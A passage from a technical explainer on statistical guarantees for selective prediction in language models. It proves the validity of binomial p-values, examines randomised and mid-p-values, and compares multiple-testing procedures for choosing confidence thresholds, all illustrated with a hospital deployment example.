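The last inequality holds because of how we chose k*. The proof relies on k having the distribution F, which we established in the first step, and would also work if F were any other distribution on the whole numbers from 0 to m.

This argument also proves the claim that the Clopper–Pearson bound U is at or above the true selective risk R with probability at least 1 − δ. F(k; q) equals δ at q = U and falls as q rises, so U can be below R only if F(k; R) is below δ. That happens with probability at most δ, whatever R is. The proof doesn't need the stochastic ordering, because it doesn't involve comparing R with a target.

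### Step 5: averaging over m

So far m has been fixed, but before calibration the hospital doesn't know how many questions the rule will accept. The overall probability is a weighted average over the possible values:

P(p ≤ t) = Σ P(m) × P(p ≤ t | m), for m = 0, 1, …, n.

Each conditional probability is at most t. This includes the case m = 0, where p is set to 1 by convention. Their weighted average is therefore also at most t. The weights depend on the unknown coverage, but the bound holds for any weights.

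The bound holds for each value of m separately, which is slightly more than the hospital needs. A hospital that happens to get few accepted answers therefore has the same protection against a false certificate as one that gets many, though it will find a certificate harder to obtain.

### The proof on fifty answers

The table applies the proof to a rule with a true selective risk of 15%, where the target is 10% and the system has given 50 answers.

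| Errors (k) | p-value, computed with α = 10% | Same formula with the true rate, 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.0338 | 0.0029 |
| 2 | 0.1117 | 0.0142 |
| 3 | 0.2503 | 0.0460 |
| 4 | 0.4312 | 0.1121 |

Every number in the middle column is larger than the one to its right, as the third step requires. If the hospital could use the right-hand column, it would reject the null hypothesis at δ = 0.05 with up to three errors, and a rule with a 15% error rate has a 4.6% chance of making that few. But the hospital has to use the middle column, which allows at most one error. The same rule has a 0.29% chance of making that few, so about one hospital in 340 with such a rule would wrongly certify it.

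If a rule's true risk were exactly 10%, the two columns would be identical and the rule would pass with probability 0.0338. That is more than ten times as high, but still below 0.05.

### Why a rule exactly at the target is the worst case

The null hypothesis covers infinitely many error rates, including 10%, 12%, 15% and 60%. A valid test has to keep the chance of passing below δ at all of them, but the operator checks only the target rate. The stochastic ordering makes this sufficient, because small error counts are rarer at every error rate above the target than at the target. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) briefly gives the same reason and uses the same p-value to choose settings for a fast text generator.

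With 50 answers, the chance of passing falls from 3.4% at a true risk of 10% to 1.3% at 12% and 0.02% at 20%. Certifying a rule with a risk of exactly 10% would not be a mistake, since it meets the target, but a rule at 10.01% misses the target and passes almost as often.

If the ordering ran the other way, the calculation at the boundary would not show that the p-value is valid for higher error rates. No sensible count of errors behaves like that, but an operator can produce the same effect by computing the wrong tail, P(Bin(m, α) ≥ k), which is small when there are *many* errors. With 50 answers, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this test certifies any rule that makes ten or more errors. A rule with an error rate of exactly 10% makes that many only 2.5% of the time, so the p-value is valid at the boundary. But a rule with a 30% error rate makes that many 96% of the time, so the test would usually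 certify a rule it is supposed to reject.

### Two published proofs

Quach et al. and Jia et al. both prove that a binomial p-value is super-uniform. They both begin with stochastic dominance but handle the jumps in the distribution function differently.

*Conformal Language Modeling* applies the test to sets of candidate responses, and an error is a set with no acceptable response. Every prompt gets a set, so the count runs over all n prompts, and the proof has no need to condition on the number accepted or to average over it. Write Y for the error count, F for its true distribution function and z for the level. After using dominance to replace the target rate with the true rate, the proof of Lemma 4.1 ends with a chain of equalities:

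P(F(Y) ≤ z) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(z)) = F(F⁻¹(z)) = z.

This is the textbook argument for continuous variables. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) gives it in an appendix for a point null hypothesis and states that the variable must be continuous, but an error count is discrete.

When F has jumps, F⁻¹(z) is usually defined as the smallest value at which F is at least z, and Klenke and Mattner also use this definition. Take 50 answers, a true error rate of 10% and z = 0.05. F is 0.0338 at one error and 0.1117 at two, so F⁻¹(0.05) is 2. The four expressions in the chain are then 0.0338, 0.1117, 0.1117 and 0.05, so the first and last equalities fail.

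Using the *largest* count at which F is at or below z, which here is 1, repairs the proof. The chain then reads 0.0338 = 0.0338 = 0.0338 ≤ 0.05, which is the argument given above with k*. So the lemma is correct, although its printed proof doesn't establish it for counts. Changing the equals signs to "less than or equal to" instead wouldn't repair the proof, since 0.1117 is greater than 0.05. The faulty equalities would also imply that a rule exactly at the target passes with probability exactly δ, which is usually false.

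Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) later used the same equalities to prove that a binomial p-value is valid in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*. They have a model write a program and then remove the uncertain parts, so that what is left can still be completed into a correct program, and they use the p-value to certify the error rate. They also multiply the p-value by e, as in the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, although their losses are all 0 or 1 and don't need the factor. The p-value is still valid because the factor only makes it larger, but the test needs more data to pass. For a 10% target and δ = 0.05, the smallest error-free sample that can pass goes up from 29 to 38.

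Jia and colleagues state their result, Lemma 1 of *BalanceRAG*, for selective risk, so it matches the hospital's problem directly. Their proof conditions on the number of accepted answers and then uses inequalities throughout:

P(p ≤ t | m) ≤ P(F(k; R) ≤ t | m) ≤ t.

Finally, they average over m. The proof is sound but omits two arguments, which steps 1 and 4 above supply. It states without derivation that the accepted answers are independent with error probability R once m is known, and it cites a "generalized probability integral transform" for the last inequality. The paper also gives the null hypothesis as R > α in the main text but R ≥ α in the lemma. This small mismatch is harmless because a bound that holds for every R ≥ α also holds for every R > α.

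The version with inequalities is the better one to follow in a new proof, because it takes no extra work and shows where the test is conservative.

### Where the slack comes from

At R = α, the only inequality in the proof that can be strict is F(k*; α) ≤ t. With 50 answers, the p-value can take only 51 values, and none of them lies between 0.0338 and 0.1117, so the hospital would get the same test with any δ from 0.034 to 0.111.

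A uniform p-value would be at or below any level t with probability exactly t. For a rule with an error rate of exactly 10%, the probability equals t at the values the p-value can take, such as 0.0052, 0.0338 and 0.1117. Between those values it stays constant as t rises, so it is less than t. For a rule with an error rate of 15%, the probability is much lower even at those values. At t = 0.0338, it is only 0.0029. This second kind of slack comes from the stochastic ordering and is welcome because it means that worse rules pass less often.

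The slack from discreteness shrinks as the sample grows. With 1,000 accepted answers and a 10% target, the possible p-values near 0.05 are only about 0.01 apart. The slack matters most in small samples, where two modifications of the p-value are meant to remove it.

### The randomised p-value

The first modification adds a lottery. Draw one more number V uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, and compute

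p_rand = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k − 1) + V × P(Bin(m, α) = k).

This p-value includes a random fraction of the probability of the observed count k, whereas the ordinary p-value includes all of it. *Test statistics and p-values* (2017) describes the random number as a tie-breaker between data sets that give the same test statistic, and proves that the resulting p-value is exactly uniform.

For a rule with R = α, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m + 1 pieces, one for each possible count, each as long as the probability of its count. The observed count determines the piece, so each piece is selected with probability equal to its length. V then determines a uniformly distributed point within that piece, so the point is uniform on the whole interval.

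With 50 answers and two errors, p_rand runs from 0.0338 to 0.1117 as V goes from 0 to 1. It is at or below 0.05 when V is at most

(0.05 − 0.0338) / 0.0779 ≈ 0.21.

So the randomised test always passes a rule with one error or none, passes a rule with two errors about 21% of the time, and fails a rule with three or more. A rule with a true error rate of exactly 10% passes with probability 0.0338 + 0.21 × 0.0779, which is 5% apart from rounding.

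The test remains valid for worse rules. A rule passes with probability 1 if it makes zero or one errors, 0.21 if it makes two, and 0 if it makes three or more, so the chance of passing never rises with the number of errors. Klenke and Mattner note that if one distribution dominates another, it gives every bounded increasing function a higher or equal average, and so gives every bounded decreasing function a lower or equal one. The chance of passing is therefore again highest at R = α.

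The randomised p-value is never larger than the ordinary one, because it includes at most the whole probability of k. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) proves more generally that any super-uniform variable can be turned into an exactly uniform one that is never larger. So the randomised test certifies every rule that the ordinary test certifies, and a few more. For a rule with a 2% risk and 50 accepted answers, randomisation raises the chance of a certificate from 74% to 77%.

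That small gain comes with a serious drawback, because two hospitals with the same system and identical data could reach different decisions. Operators would also be tempted to cheat by redrawing V. An operator who saw two errors and secretly drew V ten times would get at least one passing value about 90% of the time. Committing to a value of V before grading would prevent this, but a regulator would still have to accept a safety decision that depended partly on a random number. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) calls randomisation generally undesirable in testing, and it seems especially hard to defend here.

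### The mid-p-value is not valid

The second modification replaces V by its average, one half:

p_mid = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k − 1) + ½ × P(Bin(m, α) = k).

This is the mid-p-value, which *Testing with p\*-values* attributes to Lancaster. It is attractive because it needs no random draw and is smaller than the ordinary p-value. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) treats it as a smoothed version of the randomised p-value, but warns that under the null hypothesis a test based on it can reject either less or more often than its stated level.

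With 50 answers and two errors, the mid-p-value is 0.0338 + 0.0390 = 0.0728, so an operator who had set δ = 0.08 would issue a certificate. Two errors is the largest count with a mid-p-value at or below 0.08, so a rule with a 10% error rate would receive a certificate with probability 0.112, above the 8% the operator meant to allow. The proof therefore fails for the mid-p-value at the probability integral transform.

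At δ = 0.05, using the mid-p-value makes no difference with 50 answers, because it allows one error, just as the ordinary test does. With 22 answers, it leads to false certificates too often. After 22 answers without an error, the ordinary p-value is 0.098 and the mid-p-value is half that, 0.049, so the operator would issue a certificate. A rule with an error rate exactly at the 10% limit produces such a record 9.8% of the time, nearly twice the permitted 5%. The probability of a false certificate can't exceed 2δ, because the mid-p-value is always at least half the ordinary one. A mid-p-value at or below δ therefore requires an ordinary p-value at or below 2δ, which has probability at most 2δ under the null hypothesis.

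The mid-p-value has a weaker guarantee. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, show that the uniform distribution dominates it in the *convex order*. For a rule exactly at the target, the mid-p-value therefore averages one half, as a uniform number does, and is no more spread out than one. They use this property to derive bounds for combining the results of many tests, but the hospital compares a single p-value with δ. In that comparison, the ordinary binomial p-value keeps the probability of a false certificate at or below δ, which the convex order alone doesn't guarantee for the mid-p-value.

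## How can the threshold be chosen without breaking the guarantee?

The proof covers one acceptance rule, fixed before anyone grades the calibration answers. But an operator usually wants the loosest safe threshold, because it lets the model answer the most questions, and nobody knows beforehand which threshold that is. Testing many thresholds on the same calibration set and keeping the loosest one that passes makes a false certificate more likely.

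Suppose a hospital tests ten rules, each on a separate set of 50 accepted answers, and every rule has a selective risk just above the 10% target. At δ = 0.05, each rule passes with probability 0.0338. All ten fail with probability (1 − 0.0338)^10 ≈ 0.71, so the hospital issues at least one false certificate about 29% of the time.

A looser threshold on the same score accepts everything that a stricter one accepts. This overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the score is useless, and every answer has just over a 10% chance of being wrong whatever its score. The hospital sorts its calibration answers by score and tries a threshold at each of the first 89. At least one threshold passes if there are no errors in the first 29 answers, at most one in the first 46, at most two in the first 61, at most three in the first 76 or at most four in the first 89. The chance of this is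 about 11%, more than double the permitted 5%, and trying more thresholds raises it further.

### A safe threshold does not vouch for a stricter one

Selective risk can fall as the threshold loosens, as it does in the table of ten questions, so a threshold stricter than a safe one may be unsafe.

Suppose that 10% of the hospital's questions touch on a popular misconception. The model answers them with great confidence and is wrong on 30% of them. The next 50% of questions have slightly higher uncertainty scores, and the model is wrong on only 4% of them. A strict threshold that accepts just the first group has a selective risk of 30%. A looser one that accepts both groups has a risk of

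(0.1 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.04) / 0.6 ≈ 8.3%.

The certificate applies only to the exact rule the hospital tested. If the hospital certified the looser threshold and then tightened it out of caution, its error rate would more than triple.

### Why the operator may pick any certified rule

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that at least one unsafe rule gets a certificate when the operator tests several. If a procedure keeps this rate at or below δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every certified rule is safe, including any rule the operator picks. So the chosen rule is unsafe with probability at most δ, however the operator chooses among the certified rules.

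This argument is the main theorem of *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The theorem lets the operator reuse the calibration data to choose among the certified rules. For instance, Lee and colleagues take either the certified rule with the highest coverage on the calibration set or the cheapest one that covers at least 60% of it. The operator may not pick a rule that failed the test, or an untested rule that lies between two certified ones.

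The argument doesn't depend on how the procedure controls the family-wise error rate, and there are several ways to do it.

### Bonferroni: divide δ by the number of rules

The simplest correction is to test each of N rules at level δ/N. Each unsafe rule then passes with probability at most δ/N. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and there are at most N unsafe rules, so the family-wise error rate is at most N × δ/N = δ. The proof doesn't require independent tests, so the same calibration answers can be used to test every threshold.

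With ten rules and δ = 0.05, each rule has to pass at 0.005. For a 10% target, 50 answers with no errors give p = 0.00515, which just fails, and 51 with no errors are enough. The table shows how the requirement grows for this target.

| Rules tested | Level for each | Accepted answers needed, no errors | Accepted answers needed, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 29 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 51 | 72 |
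| 100 | 0.0005 | 73 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 94 | 120 |

The number of answers required grows with the logarithm of N, the number of rules, so ten times as many rules add only about 20 to 25 answers. That is a minor increase for a large calibration set but too much for a small one.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this correction as a comparison method, testing 20 fixed thresholds at δ/20 each and taking the largest that passes.

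N is the number of *distinct* rules the operator would consider, counted before looking at any labels. Lee and colleagues declared 23 rules for their own system, so they divide by 23. They also tested scoring models that grade every step of a solution, with four ways of combining the step scores and six thresholds for each, which makes 24 rules. If a model returns a single number per answer, the four combinations are identical, so there are only six distinct rules and dividing by 24 would be four times too strict.

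### Testing in a fixed order

Bonferroni treats all the rules alike, but the operator often has a good idea of which are most likely to be safe, and *fixed-sequence testing* uses that knowledge. Before seeing any labels, the operator puts the rules in order, usually from the strictest threshold to the loosest. The operator then tests each rule in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies the rules that passed.

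Testing the rules in a fixed order needs no correction for multiple tests. The population and the order determine which unsafe rule comes first, so that rule doesn't depend on the calibration data, even though the operator doesn't know which one it is. The procedure can certify an unsafe rule only if it reaches this first one and the rule passes its test. A single fixed unsafe rule passes with probability at most δ, so the family-wise error rate is at most δ.

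The proof doesn't assume that risk rises with the threshold, so the guarantee holds even if the thresholds are tested in a bad order. A bad order reduces coverage, however. In the misconception example, the strict threshold is the first unsafe rule, so it would probably fail and end the testing before the hospital reached the safe threshold after it.

In general, the family-wise error rate is at most the probability that the first unsafe rule has a p-value at or below δ, because the safe rules before it must also pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead state that the two are equal.

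An operator who isn't sure where to begin can start at several places. With five starting points set in advance, the operator tests each sequence at δ/5 = 0.01 and certifies whatever passes on any of them. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to encourage language models to abstain, proves that this works by combining the two arguments above. A sequence produces a false certificate only if its first unsafe rule passes, which has probability at most δ/5, so the probabilities for the five sequences add up to at most δ. The first rule in each sequence now needs 44 clean answers instead of 29.

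### Stopping at the first failure or taking the largest that passes

Suppose four thresholds, from strict to loose, have p-values of 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.03. With δ = 0.05, fixed-sequence testing certifies the first two and stops at the third. An operator who takes the loosest threshold with a p-value below δ would choose the fourth. The two procedures agree whenever the p-values cross δ only once, but of the two, only fixed-sequence testing is valid without a correction.

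Suppose a hospital uses the useless score, tests thresholds one answer at a time starting at the 29th, and stops at the first threshold that fails. It issues a false certificate only if the first 29 answers are all right, which happens 4.7% of the time. If it instead takes the largest passing threshold among the first 89 answers, the chance of a false certificate is the 11% calculated earlier.

The paper on COIN describes the method in both ways. Wang and colleagues' formula for the threshold requires the Clopper–Pearson bound to be at or below the target at the chosen threshold *and at every stricter one*, which is fixed-sequence testing. They say the formula makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary because selective risk is "typically non-decreasing" in the threshold. In the implementation section, however, they select the largest threshold whose bound meets the target, without requiring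 the stricter ones to meet it, and appeal to "near-monotonicity".

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need the assumption that risk is monotone, and that assumption isn't enough to justify choosing the largest passing threshold. With the useless score, the risk is the same at every threshold, so it never falls as the threshold rises, yet the rate of false certificates still exceeds δ. The proofs in COIN's appendices cover only a single fixed threshold, not the choice among thresholds.

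The stated formula is nevertheless valid. The set of accepted answers changes only at an observed score, so checking every observed score amounts to checking every possible threshold in order. The smallest unsafe threshold is a property of the population, and a false certificate requires it to pass. (If there is no smallest one, the thresholds approach a limit with a risk of at least α, where the p-value is still valid.)

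The formula hardly ever certifies anything. If no two answers have the same score, the strictest threshold that accepts anything accepts only one answer. Then p is 1 − α (0.9 for a 10% target) if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the scan stops at once either way.

Tied scores can help the scan get past its first test. When a system samples ten answers and computes semantic entropy from the sizes of the groups, every question on which all ten agree scores zero. If at least 29 calibration questions score zero and their answers are all right, the first test passes and the scan can continue. The score has at most 42 possible values, because there are only 42 ways to divide ten answers into groups by size. The operator can work out these values before seeing any data and use them as the list of thresholds.

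On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, though, Wang and colleagues computed entropy from the model's option probabilities, which should produce few ties. With one 14-billion-parameter model and a target of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers. The stated formula would almost certainly have stopped at the first answer, so the experiments probably used the largest passing threshold.

Jia and colleagues give the algorithm for the single-threshold systems they compared with BalanceRAG. It starts from the lowest observed score and stops at the first failure. Their default score is semantic entropy with 20 samples, so ties at zero probably let the algorithm pass the first test.

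### Passing the budget across a grid

BalanceRAG has two thresholds, one without retrieval and one with it. Its candidates form a grid of pairs, which has no single natural order from strict to loose, so Jia and colleagues use *sequential graphical testing*, a method from clinical trials that *Learn then Test* also describes.

Each pair of thresholds has a budget, and the budgets add up to at most δ. If a pair's p-value is at or below its budget, the procedure certifies the pair and divides its budget among neighbouring pairs, in shares fixed beforehand. A pair that fails keeps its budget and can still be certified later if it receives more from a neighbour.

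BalanceRAG first assigns all of δ to one pair of thresholds, then moves it only to looser pairs. In the pair (i, j), the model's own threshold is i steps looser than at the start and the retrieval threshold is j steps looser. When (i, j) is certified, BalanceRAG by default moves (i + 1)/(i + j + 2) of that pair's budget to (i + 1, j) and the rest to (i, j + 1). The table shows an invented run with δ = 0.05.

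| Pair | Budget it receives | p-value | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0500 | 0.010 | yes |
| (1, 0) | 0.0250 | 0.020 | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.0250 | 0.040 | no |
| (2, 0) | 0.0167 | 0.030 | no |
| (1, 1) | 0.0083 | 0.012 | no |

Half of the start's budget goes to each neighbour. When (1, 0) passes, two thirds of its 0.025 goes to (2, 0) and one third to (1, 1). If (0, 1) had passed too, another 0.0083 would have gone to (1, 1), giving it a budget of 0.0167, which would have been enough for it to pass. With these shares, each pair d steps from the start has a budget of δ/(d + 1) if every pair before it passes.

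Jia and colleagues also tried splitting each budget evenly. In this run, (1, 1) would then have received 0.0125 and passed with its p-value of 0.012. Because the split can change which pairs pass, the operator has to choose the shares before seeing the p-values. Choosing them afterwards would be another way of searching for a lucky result. Bonferroni on a grid of nine pairs would have tested each at 0.0056 and certified none of these five.

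The procedure is valid because, just before it certifies its first unsafe pair, it has certified only safe pairs. At that point, each unsafe pair has at most the budget it would have if every safe pair had passed and sent its budget on. These maximum budgets depend on the population and the shares but not on the calibration data, and they add up to at most δ. A false certificate requires some unsafe pair to have a p-value at or below its maximum budget. Adding the probabilities of these events, as in the Bonferroni proof, shows that the probability of a false certificate is at most δ.

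Bonferroni is the special case in which each pair gets an equal share of δ and passes none of it on. In fixed-sequence testing, the pairs follow a single order and each passes its whole budget to the next.

BalanceRAG needs a starting pair, and Jia and colleagues set aside 40% of the calibration questions to choose it. In the main text, they pick the pair that accepts the most questions among the pairs with p ≤ δ on this 40%. Their algorithm listing instead requires only an observed error rate at or below α. Both rules are valid because the formal tests use the other 60%, but the second is more likely to leave the operator with nothing certified. An observed error rate just under the target is weak evidence, so the starting pair may well fail on the remaining questions. The whole budget would then stay on that pair, and the system would certify nothing.

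The same grid can also control a second quantity, such as how often the system retrieves documents. Each pair then has two p-values, one for each limit, and Jia and colleagues use the larger. If a pair breaks either limit, the larger p-value is at least as big as the valid p-value for that limit, so no further correction is needed.

### Binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv try to keep the number of tests small. They sort the m calibration examples by confidence and test the threshold in the middle. If it passes, they try a looser one, and if it fails, they try a stricter one, halving the range each time. The search takes k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, and each test uses the level δ/k. With 5,000 examples there are 13 steps. At δ = 0.05 and a 10% target, a threshold needs at least 53 accepted answers to pass, even if none of them is wrong. A Bonferroni correction over all 5,000 thresholds would raise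 that minimum to 110. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same search to decide when to trust a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

The published proof adds up the k error probabilities, as in a Bonferroni correction, and treats each threshold as fixed, but only the first one is fixed. The second is one of two possible thresholds, depending on the first result, and the third is one of four. Thirteen steps can lead to any of thousands of thresholds, and the proof doesn't account for this dependence on earlier results.

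The proof can be repaired if the grid of thresholds is fixed in advance and selective risk never falls as the threshold loosens. The repair uses the path the search would follow if every safe threshold passed and every unsafe one failed. The population determines this path, which has at most k thresholds. The real search leaves the path if it passes an unsafe threshold on it, which has probability at most δ/k for each one. It also leaves the path if it fails a safe threshold, but then it moves to stricter thresholds, which are all safe when risk is monotone. The total probability of a false certificate is therefore at most δ. Without monotone risk, failing a safe threshold can lead the search to unsafe thresholds that aren't on the path, and this argument no longer works.

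The algorithm also returns the last threshold it examined and its bound, even if that threshold failed, so an operator has to check that the bound is at or below the target before using the result.

### Thresholds taken from the calibration scores

Many systems use the calibration scores themselves as candidate thresholds. This makes the threshold random, but the original proof assumed a fixed one. Balaji's result, mentioned earlier, provides an exact fix for one common case.

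Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, and the hospital decides in advance to set the threshold at the 30th lowest calibration score, T. Then 29 questions score below T. The questions were drawn independently, and all we have learned about each of these 29 is that its score is below T. So, given T, they are independent draws from the population of questions that score below T. Each of their answers is wrong with probability R(T), the selective risk of the rule with threshold T, so the number of errors follows Bin(29, R(T)).

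The binomial test on those 29 answers is therefore valid for each possible value of T. Averaging over T, as the original proof averaged over m, shows that the test is valid overall.

We have to leave out the 30th answer because we know its score exactly. Its chance of being wrong is the error rate at the threshold, which can differ from the average below it. Suppose answers near the threshold are almost always right, and the errors come from confident misconceptions at lower scores. A hospital that puts the threshold at the 29th score and counts all 29 answers will certify the rule if none is wrong. But the 29th answer is almost certain to be right, so a rule with a selective risk of 10% passes with probability close to 0.9^28 = 5.2%, slightly above δ. Dropping the answer at the threshold removes the problem and loses little data.

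When scores are tied, the argument still works if the deployed system accepts only scores strictly below T. The hospital then receives none of the answers that score exactly T, and there may be many of them.

A related argument covers a search over every calibration score. Each question's score can serve as a threshold, and the other n − 1 questions can test it because they are still independent draws. There are n such tests, and the hospital can run each at δ/n.

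In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) face this problem with two thresholds. They have a language model judge whether another model's answers are correct, and let the judge search the web when it is unsure. Their main method tries every pair of observed scores as thresholds, computes the Clopper–Pearson bound for each pair at level δ, and keeps the passing pair that accepts the most. They prove the bound for a fixed pair, but the search doesn't stop at a first failure or divide δ among the pairs, so the proof doesn't cover the pair it selects.

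They also report a version that divides δ by the number of threshold pairs. With 500 calibration questions and no tied scores, that number would be 250,000. At δ = 0.05 and a 10% target error rate, a certificate would then need at least 147 accepted judgements without an error, compared with 29 for a single pair. Strictly, the two questions whose scores set the thresholds should also be left out of the counts.

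Requiring a minimum count of accepted answers also lets calibration scores influence the choice of threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* uses a preset grid of 200 thresholds but starts its fixed-sequence scan at the first one that accepts at least 20 answers, which avoids a useless test on a single answer. With Bonferroni, dropping thresholds that accept few answers is harmless as long as the operator still divides by the full number, since it can only remove certificates. In a fixed sequence, dropping them makes the first unsafe rule tested depend on the calibration scores. The guarantee still holds if risk rises steadily with the threshold, but otherwise the usual proof has a gap, though the effect is probably small. An operator can close the gap by using other data to fix the starting threshold.

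### A preset grid or a separate split?

A grid of thresholds fixed in advance leaves all the calibration labels free for testing, but it can miss the region where the scores lie. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a score for detecting unusual images whose values all lay between 0.890 and 0.899. Only nine of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds fell in that range, so they had to rescale the score by hand. The operator can easily avoid this problem by running the system on a separate batch of unlabelled questions, whose answers nobody has to grade, and putting the grid points at, say, every tenth percentile of their scores.

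The alternative is to split the labelled data, choose one threshold on the first part and test it once, at the full δ, on the second. This avoids a correction for testing several thresholds, but leaves fewer labels for the test. Suppose the hospital's preferred threshold accepts 100 of its calibration answers. The table gives the chance that this threshold passes the test if its true risk is 2%, the target is 10% and δ = 0.05.

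| Procedure | Answers in the test | Level | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, ten thresholds | 100 | 0.005 | 2 | 68% |
| Split, 39 to choose and 61 to test | 61 | 0.05 | 2 | 88% |
| Fixed sequence | 100 | 0.05 | 4 | 95%, if all earlier thresholds pass |

The split does better than Bonferroni here, but the table assumes that the hospital chose this threshold from the 39 answers. With so few answers, it could easily have chosen a worse one. Bonferroni also gives the hospital nine other chances to certify a threshold. Fixed-sequence testing is the best choice when the strict thresholds are reliable and accept enough answers to pass. It does badly when the model's most confident answers include many mistakes.

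Angelopoulos and colleagues combine the approaches by using one part of the data to learn a promising order for the rules and the other part to run the fixed sequence. The order can be as complicated as the operator likes, because the labels in the second part did not influence it.

### Using the same labels twice

Suppose the hospital's rule fails the test. The engineers read the wrong answers, rewrite the prompt and test again on the same questions. If the new prompt fixes only those answers, the system may pass the second test even though it is no better on other questions. In the extreme case, a system that had memorised the calibration set would make no errors on it. A Bonferroni correction can't account for this, because nobody can list the prompts the engineers would have written if they had seen other errors.

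An operator can safely reuse calibration data if the reuse is planned. To find out how much calibration data an image classifier needs, *ShiftGuard* uses the first 250, the first 500 and all 1,000 of the same calibration images. It counts every combination of scoring method, threshold and number of images as a separate test, and divides δ among them all. With probability at least 95%, all the resulting bounds hold together. The study could therefore apply two risk targets without further correction, and an operator may even choose the target after seeing the bounds.

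After an unplanned change, the hospital needs new labels. It also needs to limit the total chance of a false certificate across all attempts, because ten attempts on ten fresh calibration sets carry the same 29% chance of a false certificate as the ten independent tests above. The hospital can set a total of δ = 0.05 and, for instance, test at level 0.025 on the first attempt, 0.0125 on the second and half the previous level each time after that. The levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many attempts it makes.

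The uncertainty score can also break the guarantee if engineers train it on the calibration labels to predict which answers are wrong. Whether the system accepts one question then depends on the labels of the others, so the error count is no longer binomial. The trained score will usually look better on those questions than on new ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* avoids this by using a slice of the training data that doesn't overlap with the calibration set to learn how to combine several scores. Given that slice, the combined score is a fixed function, and the original proof applies unchanged.

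Lee and colleagues tried a compromise when they compared PriceCheck with a classifier trained on the calibration labels. They divided the calibration answers into four parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other three, so no answer influenced the model that scored it. This removes the most obvious bias. But they used the four models together on the test questions, so the rule they would deploy differs from the four rules that produced the calibration counts. The binomial proof doesn't cover that difference, and they relied on the error rate on held-out answers to check the result.

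## What exactly is promised, and how do other guarantees differ?

In a certificate with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the 10% is an upper limit on the average error rate over all the questions the rule accepts, and the 95% (1 − δ) describes the procedure that issued the certificate. Readers can easily misapply the 10% to a single answer or a single group of patients, and the 95% to a particular certificate.

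### One answer and ten answers

An answer that scores just under the threshold is usually riskier than the average accepted answer. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* gives figures for a 32-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, over 100 random splits of the data. A strict threshold accepted 67% of the answers, and 5.4% of those were wrong. A looser one accepted a further 10%, and 23% of those were wrong. The error rate over everything the looser threshold accepted was 7.8%. A certificate that this rate is at most 10% could therefore be true, even though a user whose answer scored between the two thresholds would face more than twice the certified rate.

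Batches of answers vary by chance as well. Suppose the certified rule has a selective risk of 5%, half the target, and the system answers ten questions a day. The probability of two or more errors in a day is

1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 0.086.

On about one day in twelve, at least 20% of the answers are wrong, even though the rule's risk has not changed. In a batch of 100 answers, the same rule makes more than ten errors only 1.1% of the time. A rule with a risk of exactly 10%, which also meets the target, makes more than ten errors 42% of the time.

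Many papers report how often the error rate on a held-out test set exceeded the target. A test set is also a batch, so its error rate can exceed the target by chance even when the threshold is safe. The reported count includes these cases along with the unsafe thresholds, so it doesn't estimate the chance of a false certificate.

### How many certificates are true?

An unsafe rule passes the test at most 5% of the time. The share of issued certificates that are false also depends on what fraction of the candidate rules were unsafe.

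Suppose a regulator gives the 50-answer test to 100 systems. Ninety have a selective risk just above the 10% target, and ten have a risk of 2%. Each of the ninety bad systems passes with probability 3.4%, so about three get certificates. Each of the ten good ones passes with probability 74%, so about seven do. Roughly 29% of the certificates are therefore false, even though the test's guarantee holds for every system. That share would be about 4% if half the systems were good, and 100% if none were.

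A regulator who expects mostly weak candidates can ask for more data and a smaller δ. With 200 accepted answers and δ = 0.005, the test allows at most nine errors. Nearly all the good systems then pass, along with 0.35% of the bad ones, and the share of false certificates falls to about 3%.

### A safe average can hide an unsafe group

Suppose 90% of the accepted answers concern adults and 10% concern children, and that 2% of the answers about adults and 40% of the answers about children are wrong. The overall error rate is 5.8%. A certificate that this rate is at most 10% would be true, but a children's ward should not use the system.

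If the hospital knows the groups in advance, it can run a separate binomial test on each. With a Bonferroni correction for five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers instead of 29. If every group has a selective risk below 10%, so does any mixture of them, which gives the hospital some protection against changes in who uses the system.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this protection on science exam questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. They sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own uncertainty, calibrated on equal shares of each, and tested on a set in which half were hard. The table shows how often the observed error rate exceeded the 10% target.

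| Model | One threshold for everyone | A threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The same model's uncertainty defined both the groups and the thresholds, so the failure might have resulted from the test's design. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a different model's uncertainty to measure difficulty. The error rate still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials with the single threshold, compared with 2% to 7% with the separate thresholds.

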